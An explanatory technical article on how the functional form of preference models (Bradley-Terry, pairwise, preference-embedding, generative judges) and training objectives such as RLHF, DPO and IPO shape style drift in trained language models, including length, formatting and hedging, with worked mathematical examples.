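# How the functional form of a preference model shapes the style of the trained policy

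## From human comparisons to a trained model's style

Preference training is the stage of language model development in which developers shift the model's answers toward the ones people like better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after instruction tuning, in which it learns to reply to a question instead of continuing it. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write down what makes an answer good. In the best-known version of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect many such choices, train a second model, called the preference model, to predict them, and use it to train the language model.

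Much of what preference training changes is style. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how a model from Tülu 3, a family with a fully published training recipe, explains RLHF before and after preference training. With instruction tuning alone, the model answers in four paragraphs of plain prose. After preference training, it gives similar information at greater length, with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. The answer grew even though the developers used a variant of preference training meant to control length.

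Preference models differ in functional form, meaning the inputs they take, the outputs they produce and the patterns of preference they can represent. It is hard to tell from a trained policy whether functional form by itself affects style, because the form is only one part of a long training pipeline.

### One prompt, two answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates several habits of style with the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One answer is a single sentence that mentions heart health, bones and mood. Another puts the same three benefits in a numbered list. Suppose an annotator picks the list.

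The training data keeps a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer from that judgment. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is (early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale), but developers usually reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. The data also leaves out the reason for the choice. In an example from Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, an annotator chooses a reply that adds a date and a mention of the Eiffel Tower over one that just says "Paris". The annotator may have preferred the extra facts or the extra length, but the label is the same in both cases.

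Developers then fit a preference model to thousands of these records. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach others followed, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. The preference model normally starts as a language model and is trained to predict the annotators' picks. If lists won often in the data, the fitted model will tend to favour lists on prompts no annotator saw. Developers need this generalisation because nobody can label every answer, but it also means that a layout preference learned from exercise advice carries over to tax law.

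The third step trains the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. For the exercise question, it might produce prose 70% of the time and a list 30% of the time. The policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the preference model evaluates them, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The classic optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate preference model.

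The preference model only approximates human judgment, so optimising for its ratings alone would push the policy toward whatever it rates highest, including text that no reader would want. Developers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start. For each answer the policy writes, both models compute the answer's probability. The penalty is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is zero if they are equal and positive if the answer has become, say, ten times more probable. The average over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. A coefficient, beta, scales the penalty, and a smaller beta lets the policy move further from its starting point toward answers the preference model rates highly. The KL penalty does not distinguish style from substance, so it applies whether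 the new answers are better informed or only longer.

### Four traits of style

"Style" could cover almost anything about a text, including tone and humour. Four traits are both commonly studied and countable: length, formatting, hedging and diversity. Style drift is the change in any of these traits between the reference policy and the trained policy.

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure. Researchers count the tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in each response and average the counts over a fixed set of prompts.

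Formatting means visible structure: headings, bulleted and numbered lists, bold text, and often emojis. A program can count these marks in each answer, or record only whether they occur. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a yes-or-no flag for lists. The flag is robust, but it doesn't distinguish an answer with one short list from one made entirely of nested bullets.

Hedging is the use of words that lower a writer's commitment to a claim ("may", "in many cases", "it depends"), together with caveats and disclaimers. It is usually measured in hedges per thousand words, because a raw count would rise with length even if the style stayed the same. Word lists are an unreliable way to count hedges, since "may" can express doubt, give permission or name a month. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had a similar problem when they counted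 contrastive phrases, chiefly "rather than", in research papers by matching text patterns. They checked a sample of matches for a related pattern, "X, not Y", by hand and found that only 35 percent were genuine in papers from 2019, compared with 75 percent in papers from 2026. When a pattern's error rate differs between two sets of texts, it can distort the measured difference between them, and this could also happen when comparing a reference policy with a trained one.

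Hedging is also different from vagueness. In Bharadwaj and colleagues, the vague answer about exercise is that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. This answer is confident but gives little information, and a count of hedges would miss its vagueness because it contains no hedges.

Unlike the other three, diversity is a property of a set of answers to the same prompt, so measuring it requires repeated sampling. Two possible measures are the share of word sequences that occur only once in the set and the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers. Another approach is to measure predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models through instruction tuning and DPO, and used a model from the other family to measure how predictable their short stories were. The trained models' stories were 7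 to 9 percent less surprising per token in one family and 24 to 25 percent less in the other. Predictability is a useful but imperfect proxy, because a policy that returned the same eccentric story every time would score as surprising despite having no diversity.

### Where style can enter

Length was the first of these traits to be studied systematically. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that PPO raised the average answer length on WebGPT, a set of questions with human-labelled answers, from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length, only about 2 percent of the gain in the preference model's score remained. PPO with a reward for length alone won 56 percent of simulated comparisons against the starting model, nearly matching the 58 percent it won with the learned preference model. They traced the problem mainly to the preference models,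 all of which gave each answer a single score.

That result concerns models and datasets from 2023, and it does not show where a preference for longer answers comes from in general. Style can enter at five points: the annotators' tastes, the answers sampled for comparison, the form of the preference model, the optimiser, and the judge used for evaluation.

Annotators prefer some styles to others. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training collection, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. According to *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten plain-language concepts, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", account for much of the preference signal across six common datasets. Preferences also vary between groups. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*,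 Movva et al. report that Reddit users favour informality and jokes, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM mark them down. With the same kind of preference model, a policy could therefore end up chatty or formal depending on which of these datasets it was trained on.

The sampled answers limit what any annotator can express. If both answers to every prompt are lists, the data contain nothing about lists against prose. The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* accordingly describes two things separately, the preferences a dataset is able to measure and the preferences its annotators express. Sampling can also build in an imbalance. On the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the label 56, 60 and 63 percent of the time. When they removed examples from one of them, a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, until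 longer and shorter winners balanced, the trained policy's answers averaged 148 tokens. With the full data they had averaged 257, and before any preference training 203. So a change of data alone, with the form of the preference model fixed, turned a lengthening into a shortening. (On another of the datasets the same balancing left the preference model's taste for length almost intact.)

The models that wrote the sampled answers may also affect the trained model's style, though less obviously. *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises the possibility that preference models reward the style of model families that are common in the training data, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The evidence is a correlation between an answer's score and how typical the answer is of a given model. This is suggestive, but other explanations are possible.

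The preference model can add stylistic preferences of its own. To test this, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared the models' preferences with people's. Averaged over five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the presence of the feature had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with the choices of a strong preference model (+0.36). The preference models stayed fairly close to people on list structure, which people also like, but disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

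The optimiser determines how far the policy shifts toward outputs the preference model scores highly. Singhal and colleagues tripled the coefficient on the KL penalty without changing the preference model. The average WebGPT answer fell from 230 tokens to 120, and the preference model's score fell too. The same change barely affected length on their other two datasets, so the effect of a setting does not carry over reliably from one dataset to another.

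The evaluation judge comes last and has no part in training, but it determines which changes count as improvements. Today it is often another language model. If the judge favors long answers, longer answers will count as progress, which is why evaluators now commonly use a length-controlled win rate. Nik Khah and Bahreini found almost no sign that training a model to write predictable prose makes it favor such prose as a judge. No trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. However, the same judges no longer reliably preferred a story to its own words in scrambled order, so a small trained judge may be unreliable for reasons that have little to do with self-preference.

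### How much belongs to the form?

Three families of preference model are relevant here. A scalar model gives each answer a score that doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with. A pairwise model takes both answers as input and compares them. A general preference model estimates the probability that one answer beats another without assuming that each answer has a single underlying score, so it can represent preferences in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

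The word "pairwise" causes some confusion because it describes both data and models. Nearly all preference data are pairwise in that someone compared two answers, and the standard scalar model learns from such data. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that pairwise preferences encourage phrases like "rather than", since someone comparing single answers can reward the phrase once but cannot see how tiresome it becomes over a whole text. This conjecture is about the data, so if it is right, it should hold to some degree for all three families.

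There is some reason to expect the form of the preference model to matter. A scalar model gives each answer one score for tone, layout, length and accuracy combined, so an answer with a numbered list gets the same score whether the rival is a dense paragraph or another list. A pairwise model can give the list weight in the first case and none in the second. However, all the families learn from the same human choices. If annotators chose the list two times in three, any model that fits the data well will have learned to favour lists, and the form may only affect the details.

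Existing comparisons between kinds of preference model can easily mislead about the effect of form when the models also differ in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four scalar models and three commercial language models that read both answers and chose one. The commercial models chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, against about 50 percent for people, while the scalar models stayed near the human rate. This does not establish that reading answers side by side causes a preference for flattery, because the two groups also differed in size, maker and training data. The scalar models were open models fine-tuned on one preference collection, and the others were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working from a prompt. The experiment had another purpose and did not separate the effects of these differences.

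A matched comparison would fit a scalar model and a pairwise or general one to the same human choices, starting from the same base model. It would then train the same policy against each with the same optimiser and count the four traits in the results. The comparison would still be imperfect because scores and probabilities are on different scales, so the same beta may keep one policy much closer to the reference policy than the other.

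## What each kind of preference model can represent

Every preference model takes a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The forms differ in how they compute this probability, which limits the patterns of preference each can learn from the same data.

### One score per answer

The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952, when it served to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$ and looks only at the difference between scores:

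$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. In preference training, the score usually comes from a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of

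$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, and it shrinks toward zero as the winner's lead grows.

The Bradley-Terry form makes preferences transitive. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, so the model cannot represent a cycle. Score differences also add. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. The model then predicts that A beats B 73 percent of the time, B beats C 73 percent of the time, and A beats C 88 percent of the time. If people match the first two rates but choose A over C only 60 percent of the time, their choices contain no cycle, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can match all three rates.

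A scalar model has to score a style trait without the rival answer as input, but it can still match annotators' choices on average. For example, annotators in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample preferred a list to an answer without one 65.5 percent of the time, and a bonus of 0.64 for lists reproduces that rate, since $\sigma(0.64)$ is about 0.655. The bonus can also vary with context because the model takes the prompt and the whole answer as input, so it can score a list higher when it covers exercise benefits and lower when it appears in a letter of condolence.

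Rating regression keeps the single score but trains it on different labels. Annotators give each answer an absolute rating $t$, say from 1 to 5, and training minimises the average of

$$\big(r(x,y) - t\big)^2$$

The best prediction under squared error is the average rating, so an answer that half the annotators rate 5 and half rate 1 should get a 3. Ratings also fix the scale. Adding 10 to the Bradley-Terry score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, which is why, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out, it is hard to find a score above which an answer is acceptable. A rating scale has a top as well. An answer that already deserves a 5 has nothing to gain from another paragraph, whereas Bradley-Terry scores have no ceiling. (The ceiling is in the labels. A regression model can still predict 5.5 for text unlike anything in its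 training data.)

Neither model can represent cycles, because each reduces an answer to one number. A model can read answers separately and still represent cycles if it keeps more than one number per answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes a model that also reads one answer at a time, but predicts a probability for every possible rating. It then computes the chance that a rating drawn for one answer exceeds a rating drawn for the other. Suppose A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. All three answers have an average rating of 5, so replacing each distribution with its average removes the cycle.

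### Both answers in one input

A pairwise model puts the prompt and both answers into a single input and outputs a number $f$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(f(x,y,y')\big)$$

$f$ does not have to be a difference between two scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs. One joins the prompt and the two answers with separators and adds a classification layer, and the other asks a language model to output 1 or 2. Either design can respond to the difference between the answers.

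The same freedom allows order effects. Swapping the answers should flip the sign of $f$ without changing its magnitude, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. A typical language model processes text from left to right, so its representation of the second answer can draw on the first, but its representation of the first can't draw on the second. Developers shuffle the order during training, yet Zhang and colleagues still describe the outputs as highly asymmetric. A more reliable fix is to run the model on both orders and use $\tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x,y,y') - f(x,y',y)\big]$, which flips sign exactly. This doubles an already large amount of computation. Comparing eight answers with one another takes eight runs of a scalar model, 28 of a pairwise model, and 56 if the pairwise model is run on both orders.

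*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested how answer order affected three language models that predicted which of two long answers people had preferred. Swapping the answers raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and lowered it by 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 for Llama 4 Scout. These figures probably understate the effect of order, because verdicts that became wrong cancel out those that became right.

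Generative judges write a critique before giving a verdict, and they come in both forms. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, give formulas for each. A comparing judge reads both answers, writes an output $o$ that ends by naming a winner, and earns a reward $R(o)$ of 1 if the human annotator agreed and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the expected reward,

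$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, y')}\big[R(o)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the judge's probability distribution over outputs. A scoring judge critiques one answer at a time. In the version that Feng and colleagues propose, the judge writes a critique $o$ and then faces a question such as "Is this response good?" The answer's score $q$ is the probability of "Yes", averaged over the critiques the judge might write:

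$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{q(x,y)}{q(x,y) + q(x,y')}, \qquad q(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, o)\big]$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with $r = \log q$. A judge of this kind cannot represent cycles or react to the other answer's style, however sophisticated its critique. (In practice a judge samples only a few critiques, so its verdicts also contain some random noise.) What a judge can represent therefore depends more on whether it reads one answer or two than on whether it is generative.

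### A vector for each answer

The preference embedding model of Zhang and colleagues, GPM, reads each answer separately but describes it with a vector. In the smallest version the vector has two numbers, $(a, b)$, and the comparison is

$$s(y \succ y' \mid x) = a\,b' - b\,a', \qquad P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma(s)$$

where $a'$ and $b'$ belong to the rival. Exchanging the answers flips the sign of $s$ exactly. Mathematicians call such a product antisymmetric, and it rules out order effects by construction. It also gives an answer a score of zero against itself, which means a 50 percent chance of winning.

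This permits cycles. If every vector has length one, each answer is a point on a circle, and an answer at angle $\theta$ scores $\sin(\theta' - \theta)$ against a rival at angle $\theta'$. It therefore beats any rival less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87.

The proof that Bradley-Terry is a special case takes one line. Let the first number be the Bradley-Terry score and the second a positive constant $c$, the same for every answer. Then

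$$s = r(x,y)\,c - c\,r(x,y') = c\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

and with $c = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry model. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained departs slightly from the proof, because they rescale each vector to length one to keep training stable. With two numbers, rescaling preserves the winner of every comparison but changes the probabilities. With four numbers the model can recover Bradley-Terry exactly, provided the scores are bounded, by putting the leftover length in a coordinate that has no effect on the product.

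Larger versions use $k$ pairs of numbers and add up the results:

$$s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_l b'_l - b_l a'_l\big)$$

A component called the scale gate computes the nonnegative weights $\lambda_l(x)$ from the prompt alone. One pair of numbers might track correctness and another concision, and the gate could give concision more weight when the user asks for a short reply. A scalar model can also weight several qualities according to the prompt, but it has to add them into one total for each response before comparing responses, while GPM keeps them separate until the comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pairs will come to represent qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and style, but their experiments measured accuracy and did not check what the pairs encode.

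With enough numbers in each answer's vector, GPM can reproduce any antisymmetric table of scores among a finite set of answers. The trained versions used between two and eight. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a two-number model cannot represent both a cycle and an answer that beats every member of it, because the members of the cycle must spread all the way round the circle, while an overall winner needs all of them within half a turn. Four numbers are enough for ordinary cases. Huang and colleagues also argue that a vector of any fixed size will fail for some cycle, but their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, so it is less clear how much this limit matters. They propose a hybrid that adds a Bradley-Terry difference to the antisymmetric product, so that one part can represent the overall ranking and the other the cycles.

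### Length liked up to a point

Suppose that readers of an answer about exercise like 200 words best, and that their liking falls away on both sides. A score that simply rises with length cannot express this, but a curved one can. With $L$ for the number of words, let

$$r(L) = -\left(\frac{L - 200}{100}\right)^2$$

Answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words then score −1, 0, −1 and −4. The 200-word answer beats the 100-word one 73 percent of the time and the 400-word one 98 percent of the time, while the 100- and 300-word answers tie. A Bradley-Terry model can learn a curve like this, with a different peak for each prompt, because a neural network computes its score. All the other forms can do the same. So if a trained scalar model keeps rewarding length well past the point where readers lose patience, its form did not make this unavoidable. The training data may have contained few overlong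 answers.

Suppose instead that readers judge an answer's length relative to the answer it is compared with. They prefer an answer that is 100 words longer, but find one that is 200 words longer bloated. A 200-word answer then beats a 100-word answer, a 300-word answer beats a 200-word answer, and a 100-word answer beats a 300-word answer. A model that gives each answer a single score can't represent this cycle. A pairwise model can, because it takes both answers as input. A two-number embedding can too, if it places answers around a circle, moving 1.2 degrees clockwise for each word. The longer answer then wins when the gap is under 150 words and loses when it is between 150 and 300. Past 300 words the longer answer wins again, which doesn't match these readers' preferences. Avoiding that would take more pairs of numbers.

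| Form | Reads | Can express a best length | Can make the value of length depend on the rival | Order can matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | one answer | yes | no | no |
| Rating regression | one answer | yes | no | no |
| Pairwise model | both answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Generative judge that scores | one answer | yes | no | no |
| Generative judge that compares | both answers | yes | yes | yes |
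| Preference embedding (GPM) | one answer | yes | yes | no |

### What the extra expressiveness buys

Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPM can learn cyclic preferences on four small datasets of 216 to 363 items each. GPM predicted every preference correctly in all four, while a Bradley-Terry model with the same 2-billion-parameter base predicted between 50 and 63 percent correctly. The Bradley-Terry model could reach at most about 67 percent, because any ranking of three answers contradicts at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle.

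Zhang and colleagues constructed the cycles artificially from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates each answer separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of answers that would form a cycle if a different criterion decided each comparison. In one example, about the history of an arts centre in Mississippi, the first answer beats the second on honesty (5 to 2), the second beats the third on truthfulness (5 to 3), and the third beats the first on helpfulness (5 to 4). Such a cycle can arise even if nobody holds circular preferences. When the four ratings are added up, the third answer has the highest total, with 17 points against 14 and 13. The test comparisons also came from the same datasets as the training comparisons, and the model was tested after 50 passes through the data. The result is a useful check on the mathematics because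 it shows that GPM can store a cycle when the labels contain one, but it provides little evidence about human taste.

GPM's advantage was smaller and less consistent on ordinary comparisons. Zhang and colleagues trained both forms on the same set of about 80,000 preference pairs, then used RewardBench to test how often each identified the better of two answers. GPM scored 82.3 percent and Bradley-Terry 74.9 percent with a 2-billion-parameter base model, compared with 91.9 and 90.6 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one. These are GPM's best results out of four vector sizes; the smallest vector scored 80.3 and 91.4 percent.

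The ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain these gains, because each test item is a separate pair, and a model that gives each answer a single score can get any number of unrelated pairs right. The vector must have helped the small model generalise in some other way. Most of the improvement came in the two chat categories, at about 12 points each, while accuracy on safety barely changed. With the larger base model, GPM's accuracy ranged from 90.2 to 91.9 percent depending on the vector size, the scale gate and the rescaling, and this range is wider than its lead over Bradley-Terry.

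Huang and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with the same two base models and a closely related training set. They used RewardBench 2, in which the model must pick the best of four answers. With the smaller base model, Bradley-Terry scored 55.9 percent and GPM scored 55.3 or 56.4, depending on the vector size. With the larger one, Bradley-Terry scored 70.1 and GPM scored 70.1 or 69.7. Their hybrid did slightly better, at 57.6 and 71.0. The large gain for the small model did not reappear, though this is not a strict replication because the benchmark is different.

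Models that read both answers have a mixed record too. Feng and colleagues trained scalar and pairwise models on the same data, starting from the same base models. The pairwise model sometimes predicted judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness better, but it was consistently worse on instruction following and mathematics. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports results for three 27-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek. Averaged over four benchmarks, the Bradley-Terry model scored 68.6, the pairwise model 69.0 and the generative judge 69.9. These averages conceal large differences between benchmarks, as the Bradley-Terry model came first on two and last on the other two. So far, more expressive models have not been reliably more accurate. But two equally accurate models can still differ in their stylistic preferences, because they may be wrong about different pairs.

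### Are cycles common?

Ordinary preference data can hardly show whether preferences form cycles. Detecting a cycle requires comparisons among at least three answers to the same prompt, but Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that each answer in a typical dataset appears in just one comparison. Most measurements therefore use language models as judges, because researchers can have them compare every pair.

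Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare answers in pairs, drawn from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4.0 to 8.5 percent of prompts, with the highest rate when the three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 20.9 to 22.9 percent. Coin tosses would produce cycles 25 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles look much like the result of random guessing.

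Other judges fall in between. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had an overall rate of 10.8 percent on answers from two public datasets. Jahan and colleagues found rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answer order causes some of these cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which covers 20 models, found that cycles were more likely in models with a strong bias toward one position and less likely in more capable models. Xu and colleagues concluded that position bias contributes to cycles but is not the only cause. They also found that no cycles remained among the 20 models they compared when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts.

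None of these studies counts cycles in human choices, and a judge's inconsistency may have little to do with people's. But human data can be cyclic even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose one reader prefers short answers, then medium, then long. A second prefers medium, then long, then short, and a third prefers long, then short, then medium. Two of the three prefer short to medium, two prefer medium to long, and two prefer long to short, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a scalar model can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no such cycle. Similarly, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes cycles in a single language model's choices to a mixture of several orderings, each consistent.

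If cycles in human preferences arise mainly from pooling different readers' judgments, a general preference model could fit the cyclic majority preference but would not recover the three readers' individual preferences.

### Is the Bradley-Terry assumption needed?

Bradley-Terry assumes that each answer has a single score and that the probability of one answer beating another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Sun and colleagues argue that the logistic assumption is unnecessary, because a preference model needs to rank answers correctly but doesn't need accurate probabilities. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true score picks out the same best answer. They call this ranking requirement "order consistency" and show that Bradley-Terry is one way of pursuing it.

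Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, which splits each comparison into two examples, one labelled as a winner and one as a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's output serves as the score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six base models and two datasets, and concluded that the classifier is an effective and more flexible substitute.

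This is an argument against the Bradley-Terry loss, not the scalar form. The classifier still gives each answer a single number, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences or a preference that depends on the style of the competing answer.

The argument applies most directly when the model chooses the best of several finished answers, because only their order matters. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the score differences. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient, beta. Stretching only the top of the scale keeps the ranking the same but gives the policy a stronger incentive to produce the highest-scoring answers. Two scalar models that rank every answer identically could therefore train policies that write answers of different lengths.

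## How the training objective turns a small preference into a large change of style

A preference model rates answers, and the training objective determines how far the policy moves toward the ones rated highly. Developers commonly use one of three objectives, all of which can turn a mild preference into a large change in style: a high average score, a high win rate against a fixed opponent, or an equilibrium in a game that the policy plays against itself.

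Suppose every answer to a prompt is either long or short, people prefer the long one 60 percent of the time, and the reference policy writes each kind half the time.

### Maximising a score

Standard RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score after subtracting the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

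This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for the score, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Putting that into the objective leaves

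$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective reaches its maximum at $\pi = \pi^*$.

The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales, so the change in the odds between two answers depends only on the difference in their scores. If people prefer long answers to short ones 60 percent of the time, a Bradley-Terry model that has learned this preference scores long answers higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A policy that originally wrote long and short answers equally often then writes long ones about 98 percent of the time, even though people prefer them only 60 percent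 of the time.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this because it is small even when the policy abandons one of two equally common styles. A policy that wrote only long answers would have a divergence of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so at this beta its penalty would be 0.069, while its average score would rise by 0.203. Even if the reference policy wrote long answers only 1 percent of the time, the same score gap would raise their share to 37 percent.

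DPO aims for the same policy by substituting the formula for $r$ above into the Bradley-Terry loss, where $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both answers. The loss then depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons. A policy trained with DPO is therefore also a scalar preference model, whose score for an answer is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

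The formula describes the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction and strength of the pressure on style than to the final length of the answers.

### Maximising a win rate

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose a different objective, identity preference optimisation (IPO). It keeps the KL penalty but replaces the score with the probability of beating an answer from a fixed opponent $\mu$:

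$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The solution has the same form as before, with an answer's win rate against $\mu$ in place of its score. If the opponent is the reference policy, a long answer is compared with another long answer half the time. It wins 50 percent of those comparisons and 60 percent of its comparisons with short answers, so its win rate is 55 percent. A short answer's win rate is 45 percent. The gap is 0.1, so at a beta of 0.1 the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, and the policy writes long answers about 73 percent of the time.

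Beta values are not comparable across the two objectives, because beta weighs the KL penalty against units of score in one and units of probability in the other. The win-rate objective also reaches 98 percent when beta is about 0.025, so it can change the policy just as much.

| Beta | Share of long answers, score objective | Share of long answers, win-rate objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
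| 0.5 | 69% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 73% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 88% |

Azar and colleagues show that both objectives maximise the average of some increasing function of the preference probability. IPO uses the probability itself. If the function is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the result is standard RLHF. The log-odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are then $r(y) - r(y')$, and averaging over the opponent's answers $y'$ subtracts the same constant from every score.

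The two scales differ most when preferences are unanimous. If everyone prefers the long answer, its log-odds are infinite, and the optimal policy never writes a short answer, however large beta is. The gap in win rate is only 0.5 (75 percent for the long answer and 25 percent for the short one), so beta still affects the policy, which writes long answers 99 percent of the time at a beta of 0.1 and 62 percent at a beta of 1.

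Most pairs in training data have only one label, so unanimous preferences are common. Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is less affected by this unanimity because its separately trained preference model underfits the data, which keeps the model's scores finite. DPO doesn't train a separate preference model, so it lacks this protection.

The loss that IPO uses in practice shows why the change in style stays moderate. Let $h$ be the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. For each comparison, IPO penalises the squared distance between $h$ and $\frac{1}{2\beta}$, which is 5 when beta is 0.1. In the example, the target for the log-odds of a long answer is therefore 5 in 60 percent of the mixed pairs and −5 in the other 40 percent. The squared loss is smallest at the average of these targets, which is 1 and gives the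 73 percent share again.

### Strong and weak preferences

Rescaling beta does not remove all of the difference between the objectives, because it scales strong and weak preferences equally and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A 99 percent preference has log-odds of 4.6, which is 11.3 times the 0.405 of a 60 percent preference. In win rate, the same preferences are 0.49 and 0.1 above an even split, a ratio of 4.9. The win-rate objective therefore gives relatively more weight to weak, widespread preferences, which include many preferences about style.

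Suppose people prefer correct answers to wrong ones 99 percent of the time and, as before, long answers to short ones 60 percent of the time. We choose beta for each objective so that a policy starting from an even split ends up correct 99 percent of the time. With the score objective, beta is 1 and the policy gives long answers 60 percent of the time. With the win-rate objective, beta is about 0.107 and the policy gives long answers 72 percent of the time.

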